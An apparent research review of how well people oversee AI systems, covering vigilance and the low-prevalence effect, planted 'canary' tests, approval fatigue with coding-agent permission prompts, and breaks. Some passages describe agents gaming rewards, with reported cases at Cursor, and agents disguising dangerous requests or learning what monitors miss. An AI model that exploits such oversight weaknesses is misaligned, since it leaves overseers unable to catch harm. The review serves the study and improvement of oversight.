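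For live monitoring, air traffic control may be a closer comparison than radar, because controllers increasingly supervise automated systems. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) had professional controllers supervise a mostly automated 45-minute simulation designed to make vigilance decline. The researchers could classify changes in vigilance from the controllers' brain activity with up to 84% accuracy. This might eventually help identify when a monitor needs relief, but it doesn't show how many failures the monitor would miss. The study also had data from only ten controllers.

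When an agent waits for permission before acting, the monitor regains some control over the pace. But the long series of requests can lead to approval fatigue.

Researchers could test this directly by placing scripted manipulation at random points in a two-hour session of AI transcripts and reporting hits and false alarms for each half-hour. They would need to include harmless conversations that look suspicious. Without them, there might be too few false alarms to tell whether readers had become less willing to flag conversations or less able to distinguish manipulation from harmless conversation. If one group read at its own pace and another saw the same conversations at a fixed speed, the experiment would also show how much of the advantage of reading transcripts comes from controlling the pace.

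## Why rare cases are missed more often, and what planted tests do

A well-rested monitor who reads saved transcripts at their own pace may still miss manipulation because it is rare. People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Most of the evidence comes from people looking for weapons, tumours or letters in pictures, so it supports only rough predictions about people who monitor AI systems.

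### Looking for a tool that is hardly ever there

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search cluttered images, somewhat like those at an airport checkpoint. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many such misses are slips. After hundreds of images without a target, people may press the "absent" key before they can stop themselves. In their experiment, twenty young adults looked for a tool among objects such as toys and birds, and half of them had an extra key that reversed their previous answer.

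| Images containing a tool | Misses without the correction key | Misses with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The second group initially missed 27% of the rarest tools but corrected well over half of those misses a moment later. Tiredness doesn't explain the pattern, because half of the participants saw the rare-tool images first and the order made no systematic difference.

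Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity has no effect when people can correct themselves, but their groups of ten were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and misses did rise from 4% to 10%. They also doubted that slips matter much in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, compared with under three seconds per image in their experiment. An undo button would therefore probably help someone approving a rapid series of actions more than someone reading long transcripts.

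### Mostly a stricter criterion

In the group without the correction key, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as tools became rarer. The standard formulas, applied to these group averages, give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, while c rises from about 0.6 to 1.0 and then 1.4. People could still tell the images apart equally well, but they reported tools less readily. The formulas can't distinguish real reluctance to report a tool from a habit of pressing the "absent" key, because both produce more misses and fewer false alarms.

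*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a much larger analysis, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. People's criterion for reporting a target was 1.80 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while discrimination did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. One study in the analysis, by Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, found that people often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves.

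Feedback made the shift larger. When people are told after each image whether they were right, they mostly learn that there was nothing to find, and they come to expect that. Without feedback, the shift reversed in some sorting tasks, and people began to count milder examples when clear ones became rare. A monitor who never learns which flags were correct might similarly start to treat ordinary politeness as flattery.

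Most monitors of AI systems probably get little feedback, but they may still come to demand too much evidence before flagging manipulation. Fleck and Mitroff gave their participants no feedback, and misses still tripled. They did tell participants how common the tools would be, and Caruso and colleagues think such expectations drive the effect. Monitors who know that manipulation is rare may therefore demand more evidence even without feedback.

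### Screeners, radiologists and very rare items

Training doesn't remove the problem. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that screeners miss rare targets too. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, professionals and novices showed no reliable difference in how far their criterion moved.

The evidence from radiology is mixed. A news report, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, describes a study that slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. The researchers compared this with a session in which six radiologists read only those 100 cases, half of which had cancer. The two readings differed in setting as well as prevalence, because a clinic has its own interruptions and consequences.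 Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite observations of the effect on two kinds of chest image, but also a chest X-ray study that found none at prevalences between 2% and 28%.

Manipulation may be far rarer than 2% in deployment. The closest data come from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs, who analysed millions of searches from the game in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, point out that some individual signs of breast cancer are also much rarer than the disease. Players may also have missed the rarest items because they had little practice recognising them.

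How often a particular illegal item appears seems to matter more than how often illegal items appear overall. Even if people monitoring AI systems encountered some form of manipulation every day, a particular form, such as a chatbot inventing a deadline, might appear only once a year. They could become good at spotting flattery and still miss the invented deadline.

People also miss rare threats more often when watching video. A trade-press report, FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon*, describes a simulation in which people watched several security cameras for two hours. They missed about 45% of threats when there were two threats and 25% when there were 25. Most of the missed events were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife.

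### One manipulative exchange in thousands

Suppose the monitor in the earlier base-rate example (a 60% hit rate, a 5% false-alarm rate and a d′ of about 1.9) got those scores in an experiment. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the criterion c rose by about 0.8 as prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. If the monitor's criterion rose by the same amount in real work, they would catch only about 30% of manipulative exchanges and raise false alarms on slightly under 1% of harmless ones. The two expert readers of the trip-planning conversations discriminated much better, but the same shift would lower their hit rate from 88% to about two-thirds.

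If one exchange in 5,000 is manipulative and a monitor reads 200 a day, the monitor sees a real case about once every 25 working days. At a hit rate of 30%, they catch one roughly every four months. Most of their flags will be wrong, which gives them another reason to become stricter about what they flag.

This strictness isn't necessarily a mistake. In signal detection theory, the criterion that keeps the total cost of errors lowest is:

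c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]

Here p is the prevalence and ln is the natural logarithm. If the prevalence is one in 5,000 and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best c for this monitor is about 4.5, which means flagging almost nothing. If a miss is 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is about 0. The monitor would then catch about 83% of manipulative exchanges and wrongly flag about 17% of harmless ones. An organisation that wants its monitors to be suspicious therefore has to tell them how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and accept the false alarms that follow.

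It is unclear how much further the criterion moves when prevalence falls below 2%. Caruso and colleagues found that it shifted roughly in proportion to the difference in prevalence. On that pattern, a fall from 2% to one in 5,000 would move it very little compared with a fall from 50% to 2%. But most of the studies they combined used prevalences between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. The Airport Scanner results suggest a much steeper decline in detection for the rarest items.

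Experiments that put manipulation or deception in every session, like the trip-planning experiment and the detective game, probably overstate how much a professional monitor would detect, because the monitor would have months to learn that nearly everything is harmless. The low-prevalence effect explains less about why ordinary users flagged almost nothing in a single short session, because they hadn't had time to get used to manipulation being rare.

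### How airports plant weapons that aren't there

Researchers have had little success in making people search more thoroughly. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failures, including forcing people to wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. The low-prevalence effect did disappear when people were told to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. But this produces a suspect in every image, and the effect returned when another team then asked people whether their pick was really a target. A monitor who has to name the most suspicious exchange in each batch would also have to decide whether it was really manipulation.

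Showing people bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, has worked better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers tried. Only the bursts raised detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms.

Airports already use a similar system called threat image projection. As a traveller's bag goes through the X-ray machine, the software adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the picture on the screen. When the screener detects it, a message immediately reveals that the image was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must attend remedial training.

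Planted images let airports measure the hit rate. Without them, airports can count the weapons that screeners stop but not the ones that get through. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate: nearly all unplanted bags are harmless, so it is roughly the share of those bags that screeners stop. An organisation monitoring AI systems could plant manipulative exchanges in the same way. If a monitor catches 70 of 100 planted exchanges and flags 1% of the rest, d′ is about 2.9 and c is about 0.9.

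### Whether planted targets raise real detection

Planted images might also improve detection of real weapons by making weapons seem more common. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rates rose in airports that had adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that hadn't. Screeners also found the work more engaging. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways. Performance data from the system are also classified, so outsiders can't easily check how well it works.

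Becker and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory by having students search for letters. In the first experiment, 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T hidden among Ls. The researchers scattered 50 extra displays among 250 ordinary ones. Each extra display contained a T, which the feedback circled. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, which had no feedback. Scattering the extra displays worked about as well as showing them in a single burst.

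In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the planted displays. The more often a letter appeared there, the more its detection improved in ordinary displays. A serious limitation was that detection of Os didn't improve at all when all the planted letters were Ts, and vice versa.

In a third experiment, planted targets raised overall detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, but eye tracking showed that students didn't inspect more items before giving up. They looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted most often. Planted tests may therefore change where people look without making them more careful in general.

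A fourth experiment showed that planted displays helped even without feedback, so people seem to respond mainly to how common the targets appear. Feedback may still be useful, because without it people don't learn which planted targets they missed.

These results are encouraging but narrow. The letters were easy to tell apart and false alarms were extremely rare, so Becker and colleagues couldn't calculate d′. They suspect that discrimination improved, but a more lenient criterion could also have contributed. In a harder task, a more lenient criterion would have produced more false alarms, as it did with the bursts.

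There is little evidence that planting test cases improves medical screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting them didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen the same images. Double screening is a demanding comparison, so planted cases might still help a person screening alone.

### Planting errors in AI output

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting known errors, called "canaries", in an AI agent's output to check whether the person overseeing the agent catches them. If they miss one, that could trigger a break, a move to other work or retraining. This is one of many measures the paper proposes, and it doesn't test it.

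A single miss is weak evidence that a monitor needs a break, because someone who catches 80% of planted errors when alert still misses one in five. A rule that instead required at least three misses in the last five planted errors would flag an alert monitor about 6% of the time, and a monitor whose hit rate had fallen to 50% half the time.

However, if one exchange in 50 is a plant and the monitor reads 200 a day, collecting five results takes more than a day. That might be soon enough to arrange retraining, but it would miss a lapse of attention that lasts an hour. If the monitor reads 25 exchanges an hour, getting five results in an hour would require one exchange in five to be a plant, and the monitor would spend about a fifth of the day reading tests.

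Frequent tests can also change what people expect. Caruso and colleagues cite a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people so willing to report a problem that the usual effect reversed. Planted errors could likewise lead monitors to flag too much, so an organisation should track false alarms as well as misses, and could also plant harmless exchanges that look suspicious.

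Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the scores to judge staff instead of supporting them. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it. A monitor whose job depends on catching planted errors has a strong reason to learn what they look like.

### Plants that don't resemble real manipulation

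The letter experiments suggest that planted tests help people find things that resemble the planted examples. An organisation that mostly planted flattery might train its monitors to look for flattery and miss a chatbot that steered shoppers with caveats and flat descriptions, as the one in the bookshop experiment did. The planted examples may not need to be exact copies of the real targets. In the experiment with bursts, people searched for guns and knives, and the weapons in the bursts differed from those in the rest of the task. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples might also help people detect a whole category, such as weapons, but nobody has established this. "Manipulation" is a much looser category than "weapons", and examples of it may share no visible feature.

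Some manipulation, such as praising a product only when it is sponsored, is visible only across many conversations, so a realistic test would need a set of conversations. A test that uses last year's tactics also may not show how well people would detect manipulation by a new model.

Monitors may learn to recognise planted exchanges rather than manipulation, especially if a message identifies each plant afterwards. The plants might be unusually short, come from a different model or fit badly with the rest of the conversation. With one plant in 50 exchanges and one real case in 5,000, a monitor sees about 100 plants for every real case. A monitor who learned the style of the plants could score as well as an excellent monitor and still miss nearly all real manipulation.

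An organisation could check whether planted cases are easier to catch than real ones by having other people examine a large random sample of the exchanges that monitors had passed. If the monitors caught 90% of the planted cases but the sample contained many real ones, the planted cases were probably too easy or too recognisable. At a rate of one real case in 5,000 exchanges, though, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about two, so the check would be slow and expensive. Later reports from users would help, but they would leave out any manipulation that nobody noticed.

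Records of the planted tests a monitor missed need protection too, because they show what the monitor tends to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide harmful behaviour. An organisation that trained the agent on these records could inadvertently teach it what its monitor is likely to miss.

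## Approving an AI agent's actions one after another

Software developers now do a version of this search for rare cases at work when they use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software by running commands on the user's computer. Many agents ask permission before doing anything risky, so the user approves a long series of mostly harmless requests while trying to finish a project. The evidence in this section is fairly direct because most of it comes from people overseeing AI agents, although few of those agents were trying to mislead anyone.

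### What a permission prompt shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users approve actions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent never asks before reading or searching files. In manual mode, it asks before running a command or modifying a file, and the user allows or refuses the action. Users can also write rules that always allow certain kinds of command, or turn off approval prompts entirely.

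Approval prompts often give the user little information on which to base a decision. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". Approving this routine-looking request authorises whatever code the script contains.

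That paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports must fall into both groups.) Because all 290 reports involve damage, they don't show how often approval prompts prevent it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the command itself. Even a careful reader may therefore miss the problem. For example, an agent might copy customer records into a folder at ten o'clock and ask to upload that folder at eleven. The upload looks harmless to anyone who has forgotten the copying.

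### Why people stop reading the prompts

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request after approving many of them. Users who read a prompt carefully usually find nothing wrong and click "approve", as they would have done more quickly without reading it. After a few dozen harmless requests, they have learned that reading makes no difference to the outcome. This could happen even to someone who is fully rested.

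People may already be in the habit of approving requests without much attention before they use an AI agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites older research showing that few users paid attention to permission screens when installing an app, and that people tended to accept consent notices that looked like familiar boilerplate.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 107 others about permission requests. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% skimming them and 20.6% approving by default (some answers overlapped). A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits.

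About three-quarters of them checked requests more closely when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, provided that people notice which kind of request they are reviewing.

Claude Code users approve almost all the prompts they see. Anthropic's earlier engineering article put the share at 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, put it at 97%. These rates seem to show much less scrutiny, but they don't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because a perfect monitor would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

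Anthropic compares this with how users respond to the agent's plans, which they reject 39% of the time. This shows that users don't approve everything the agent puts in front of them. But people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, and changing a plan is easy because the agent hasn't done the work yet. They have much less to disagree with in a request to run the project's tests, so some of the difference in rejection rates would exist even if people read both equally carefully.

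Many users avoid the prompts instead. Anthropic reports that 62% have either bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. These users haven't necessarily stopped overseeing the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. The Decoder describes the rise in interruptions in that study as small. The number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight, because some people supervise by watching the agent and stopping it.

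### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

Anthropic's August article also reports the largest direct test of whether people read permission prompts. The company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor to use the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

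The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a classifier that can decide on the user's behalf. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports the totals and the counts for the two cases where the testers and the classifier disagreed. The counts for the two cases where they agreed can be calculated from those. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

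Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline looks like approval fatigue. If testers had kept to the early rate throughout, they would have refused about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, which is still only about one in six. Most of the failure therefore came from something that was present early on, such as the habits people brought with them or the low stakes of the study.

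### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic published these results in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans, so it had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly. In a blog post with the same title as that article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) readily accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about defending the agent against malicious instructions hidden in what it reads.

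Chance isn't a serious problem for the main result. Anthropic gives no confidence intervals, but a standard calculation puts the 95% interval for the testers at about 12% to 16%. The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to assess because the article doesn't give the number of testers in each group. If only 20 testers saw the dangerous command after 50 prompts, 5% would be a single refusal, but if 200 did, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the drop.

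The article also doesn't say whether the researchers randomised the timing of the dangerous prompt. Even if they did, only people with long sessions could have seen it after 50 prompts. Those people may have worked faster, given the agent bigger tasks or been careless from the start. To show that the prompts themselves caused the decline, an experiment would have to assign people at random to see the dangerous prompt after, say, 5 or 60 others.

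The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They had no code of their own to lose, and approving a destructive command in a disposable environment isn't obviously a mistake. Several developers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed relax their checks in such environments for this reason. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

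Anthropic reports that among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment only weakly, because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, a language model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

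The classifier may also do less well on real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions the agent had attempted in real sessions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. When it missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as covered by the user's instructions. Anthropic's article on those tests describes switching to auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and warns against using it to replace careful human review of critical systems. The August results suggest that such reviewers are rare, but they don't show that careful review is ineffective.

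The dangerous command was also undisguised. Someone who read it should have recognised the problem, so 13.6% roughly estimates the share of testers who were reading, not how well people resist manipulation. A deceptive agent could put its request in a harmless-looking script or give a good reason for it, and even attentive readers might then approve it.

Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the transcript before the classifier sees it, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier did worse when Anthropic tried including both those messages and the output of the agent's tools. Human approvers usually see the agent's explanation, and nobody has yet tested whether hiding it would help them. It might not, because people may need the explanation to understand the command.

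### When approving is the whole job

People refused far more often in an experiment where supervising the AI was their only task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of errands and travel. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group of 34 people decided whether to approve or refuse each action.

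That group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. The second figure is a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic's study lacks. The two rates give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about +0.7, so people could tell the actions apart fairly well but leaned towards approving.

Several differences could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the data involved. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so refusing was routine. The session was short, and participants had already answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do. Some of their approvals also weren't really mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would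 welcome, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was away.

Showing users fewer prompts didn't make them more careful in this experiment. In a second group, a model allowed 8 harmless actions automatically and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that the user hadn't requested. Users approved 46.1% of those 7, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that saw every prompt. The difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the comparison isn't fully randomised because Yan recruited some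 of the third group later.

An 18-action session is too short to show much about fatigue, so these results don't rule out a benefit from cutting hundreds of prompts to a few dozen. But they suggest that people won't automatically give the remaining prompts the attention they save.

### Code that passes its tests

Reviewing finished work should be easier in some ways, because the person can take their time. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Two of the agent's solutions were correct. Two contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. The other two contained a "silent defect", an error that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks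 covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%); one task had no usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so asking how sure they were would have revealed little about whether they had fixed it.

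Unlike most of Anthropic's testers, nearly all of them did check, going beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often in ways that couldn't have exposed the error. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero.

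| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. In five cases, they had the evidence on the screen but misread it. The largest drop was between the cases where participants checked something and those where they checked the right thing, so showing people what to check would help more than encouraging them to check more.

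Some defects were also much harder to catch than others. Participants caught the refund error in 9 of 12 attempts, but caught an error that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable in only 1 of 12. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends partly on which errors the researchers chose. More skilled programmers did better.

### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected a visible failure to make people more suspicious of the next solution. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure briefly restores people's attention, and that one success may be enough for them to lose it again.

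This finding would be important if it held up, but the groups were very small, and the 11 tasks came from six people. A statistical test that accounted for this gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

The drop is also oddly large. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure. If a failure gives people a temporary boost, they should later return to about 39%, not fall to 9%. Even if the tasks were independent, though, the 95% interval for that 9% (1 of 11) extends from below 1% to about 41%, so a return to the earlier rate is still possible. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one.

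They improved much more between the two halves of the session, fixing 27.8% of silent defects in the first half and 51.4% in the second. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them which of their solutions were wrong. Practice may account for some of the gain. People don't inevitably get worse at oversight as they do more of it, and learning the results of earlier decisions may help. But someone who approves a harmful command may not find out for weeks, if ever.

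### Complacency and alert fatigue

Researchers studied similar problems in cockpits and hospitals long before coding agents existed. One is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less because it has been working well. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people performed simulated flight tasks while an automated system monitored for faults. After about 20 minutes, they detected far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring for faults was their only task, they detected failures well whether the system's reliability was constant or varied.

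Both findings fit the evidence on coding agents. An agent whose requests are almost always harmless is a nearly constant form of automation, and its user nearly always has other work to do. The second finding may also help explain why Yan's participants, who were only supervising, did better than Anthropic's testers, who were also coding.

Alert fatigue is the tendency of doctors and nurses to ignore computer warnings when they get too many. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary-care clinicians became 30% less likely to act on a computer reminder with each additional reminder during the same patient's visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient also made them less likely to act. Heavy workloads alone didn't, and clinicians didn't gradually stop responding to a new reminder in the months after it was introduced.

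If approval prompts work the same way, repetition within a session would do more harm than long experience with the tool, and removing duplicate requests would be a good place to start. But the comparison is loose. If a doctor ignores a clinical reminder that something may need attention, things stay as they were, whereas a user who carelessly approves a permission prompt lets the action go ahead. Carelessness is therefore riskier with permission prompts, which also usually lack a warning that might prevent it.

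### Approvals as training data

An inattentive approver can let a bad action through. Mitchell and colleagues argue that inattention could also make future systems harder to oversee, even if nobody intends it. Tired people approve things they haven't examined, especially if the explanation is fluent. If developers train a system on those approvals, much as RLHF uses people's ratings, they will reward whatever gets approved easily, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. People will then find the output even easier to approve without thinking, and their approvals will become even less informative.

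Inattention weakens the training signal. Suppose people approve every sound action and refuse 13.6% of harmful ones, as in Anthropic's study. Sound actions are then approved 13.6 percentage points more often than harmful ones. If people refuse only 5% of harmful actions, the gap shrinks to 5 points. Sound actions are still approved more often, so inattention alone wouldn't train a system to do harm. The loop also requires that looking acceptable be easier to learn than being acceptable, which is plausible for difficult tasks and less so for easy ones.

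Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals and can produce an updated model every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, the company tracks whether the agent's edits stay in the code and whether users send dissatisfied follow-ups. Its models also learned to game the rewards. Some produced broken commands to avoid negative scores, and some put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

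| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People scrutinise requests less as approvals pile up | Anthropic's figures and developers' own accounts point this way, but no randomised test has confirmed it |
| Developers train models on users' reactions | Cursor does this |
| Models learn to earn good scores without doing good work | Cursor has seen this happen |
| Models learn to take advantage of inattentive approvers | Conjecture |
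| Their output then makes people less attentive | Conjecture |

The gaming at Cursor doesn't quite fit the conjecture, because unnecessary questions give the user more to deal with. Cursor's signals also aren't approval clicks, although an edit may stay in the code because nobody read it. The closest evidence on whether training for approval makes errors harder to catch is the disputed RLHF study by Wen and colleagues. Its evaluators were short of time, but they weren't tired from hundreds of approvals.

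Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep track of. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as the agents change. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did improve within a single session, but only after being told which solutions were wrong.

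Mitchell and colleagues argue that explanations demand attention from reviewers who are already running out of it, and can increase misplaced trust. They therefore disagree with those who think better explanations and records of the agent's reasoning will solve the problem, though they agree that both are necessary. A prompt that described a command's effects would still be better than one that showed only the command.

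A developer could also break the loop without making anyone more attentive, by giving less weight to approvals made within a second or by rewarding the agent for code that still works a month later. Mitchell and colleagues accept that training on people's preferences can be part of an oversight system if developers check the approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. They also warn that training on feedback from AI systems weakens human feedback as a corrective, but such training would weaken this loop too, because fewer of the approvals would come from tired people. A model could still learn to produce whatever the automated judge tends to pass. Anthropic's classifier didn't get worse after 50 prompts, but it had consistent blind spots that a model could learn to exploit in training.

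## Breaks, shift limits and rotation between tasks

If monitors pay less attention as a session goes on, an employer can let them rest, limit how long they watch or move them to other work. Researchers have measured the effects of such schedules in laboratories, airports and breast screening, but apparently not on people overseeing AI systems. Moving a person between kinds of work, or to rest, is called task rotation. (Replacing monitors to limit a system's influence on them serves a different purpose.)

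### What a break restores

A break might help for at least two reasons. A long watch may use up a limited mental resource, in which case the monitor needs time to recover and demanding work during the break would interfere. If people instead stop keeping a goal in mind because it never changes, they may only need to set it aside briefly, and switching to a different task would be enough.

Ariga and Lleras think breaks help people concentrate by briefly interrupting their goals. The University of Illinois News Bureau quotes Lleras as saying that "deactivating and reactivating your goals allows you to stay focused". He recommends brief breaks during long tasks such as studying for an exam.

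Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, compared rest with a change of task. Participants watched for visual signals. Partway through, some rested completely, some switched to a different watching task with letters and numbers, and others carried on. A second experiment added two groups who did short memory tasks during the interruption. Afterwards, the people who had rested did best and those who had carried on did worst, while results for the other tasks varied.

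If putting the goal aside were enough, the other tasks should have worked as well as rest. But someone who switches to watching for letters still has the goal of watching for something, so the comparison isn't decisive. Moving a monitor from reading transcripts to approving an agent's actions is probably more like that switch than like rest.

In breast screening, people become less ready to flag a case as a session goes on, and a break seems to restore that readiness. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that English experts recalled about 5% of women when they started reading mammograms after a break of at least eight hours, and about 4.7% when they started after any break of 20 minutes or more. The second figure includes overnight breaks, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers analysed short and long breaks separately.

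Most of the extra recalls after a break were false alarms, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts work without interruption and choose their own breaks. But people monitoring AI systems may become so strict about what they flag that they miss a lot of manipulation. For them, breaks that reset this strictness could be worth the extra false alarms.

### The European 20-minute limit

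Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, airport screeners should normally review X-ray images of cabin baggage for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. The same limit applies to hold baggage, but only when the images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Screeners don't have to rest during the ten minutes, and they often move to another task at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand.

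The Commission's time limit for screeners probably comes from general vigilance research, in which performance often fell after about 15 minutes, rather than from a measured decline among screeners. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) give this explanation in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, but their evidence is a conversation with an airport security expert, so the Commission's reasoning remains uncertain.

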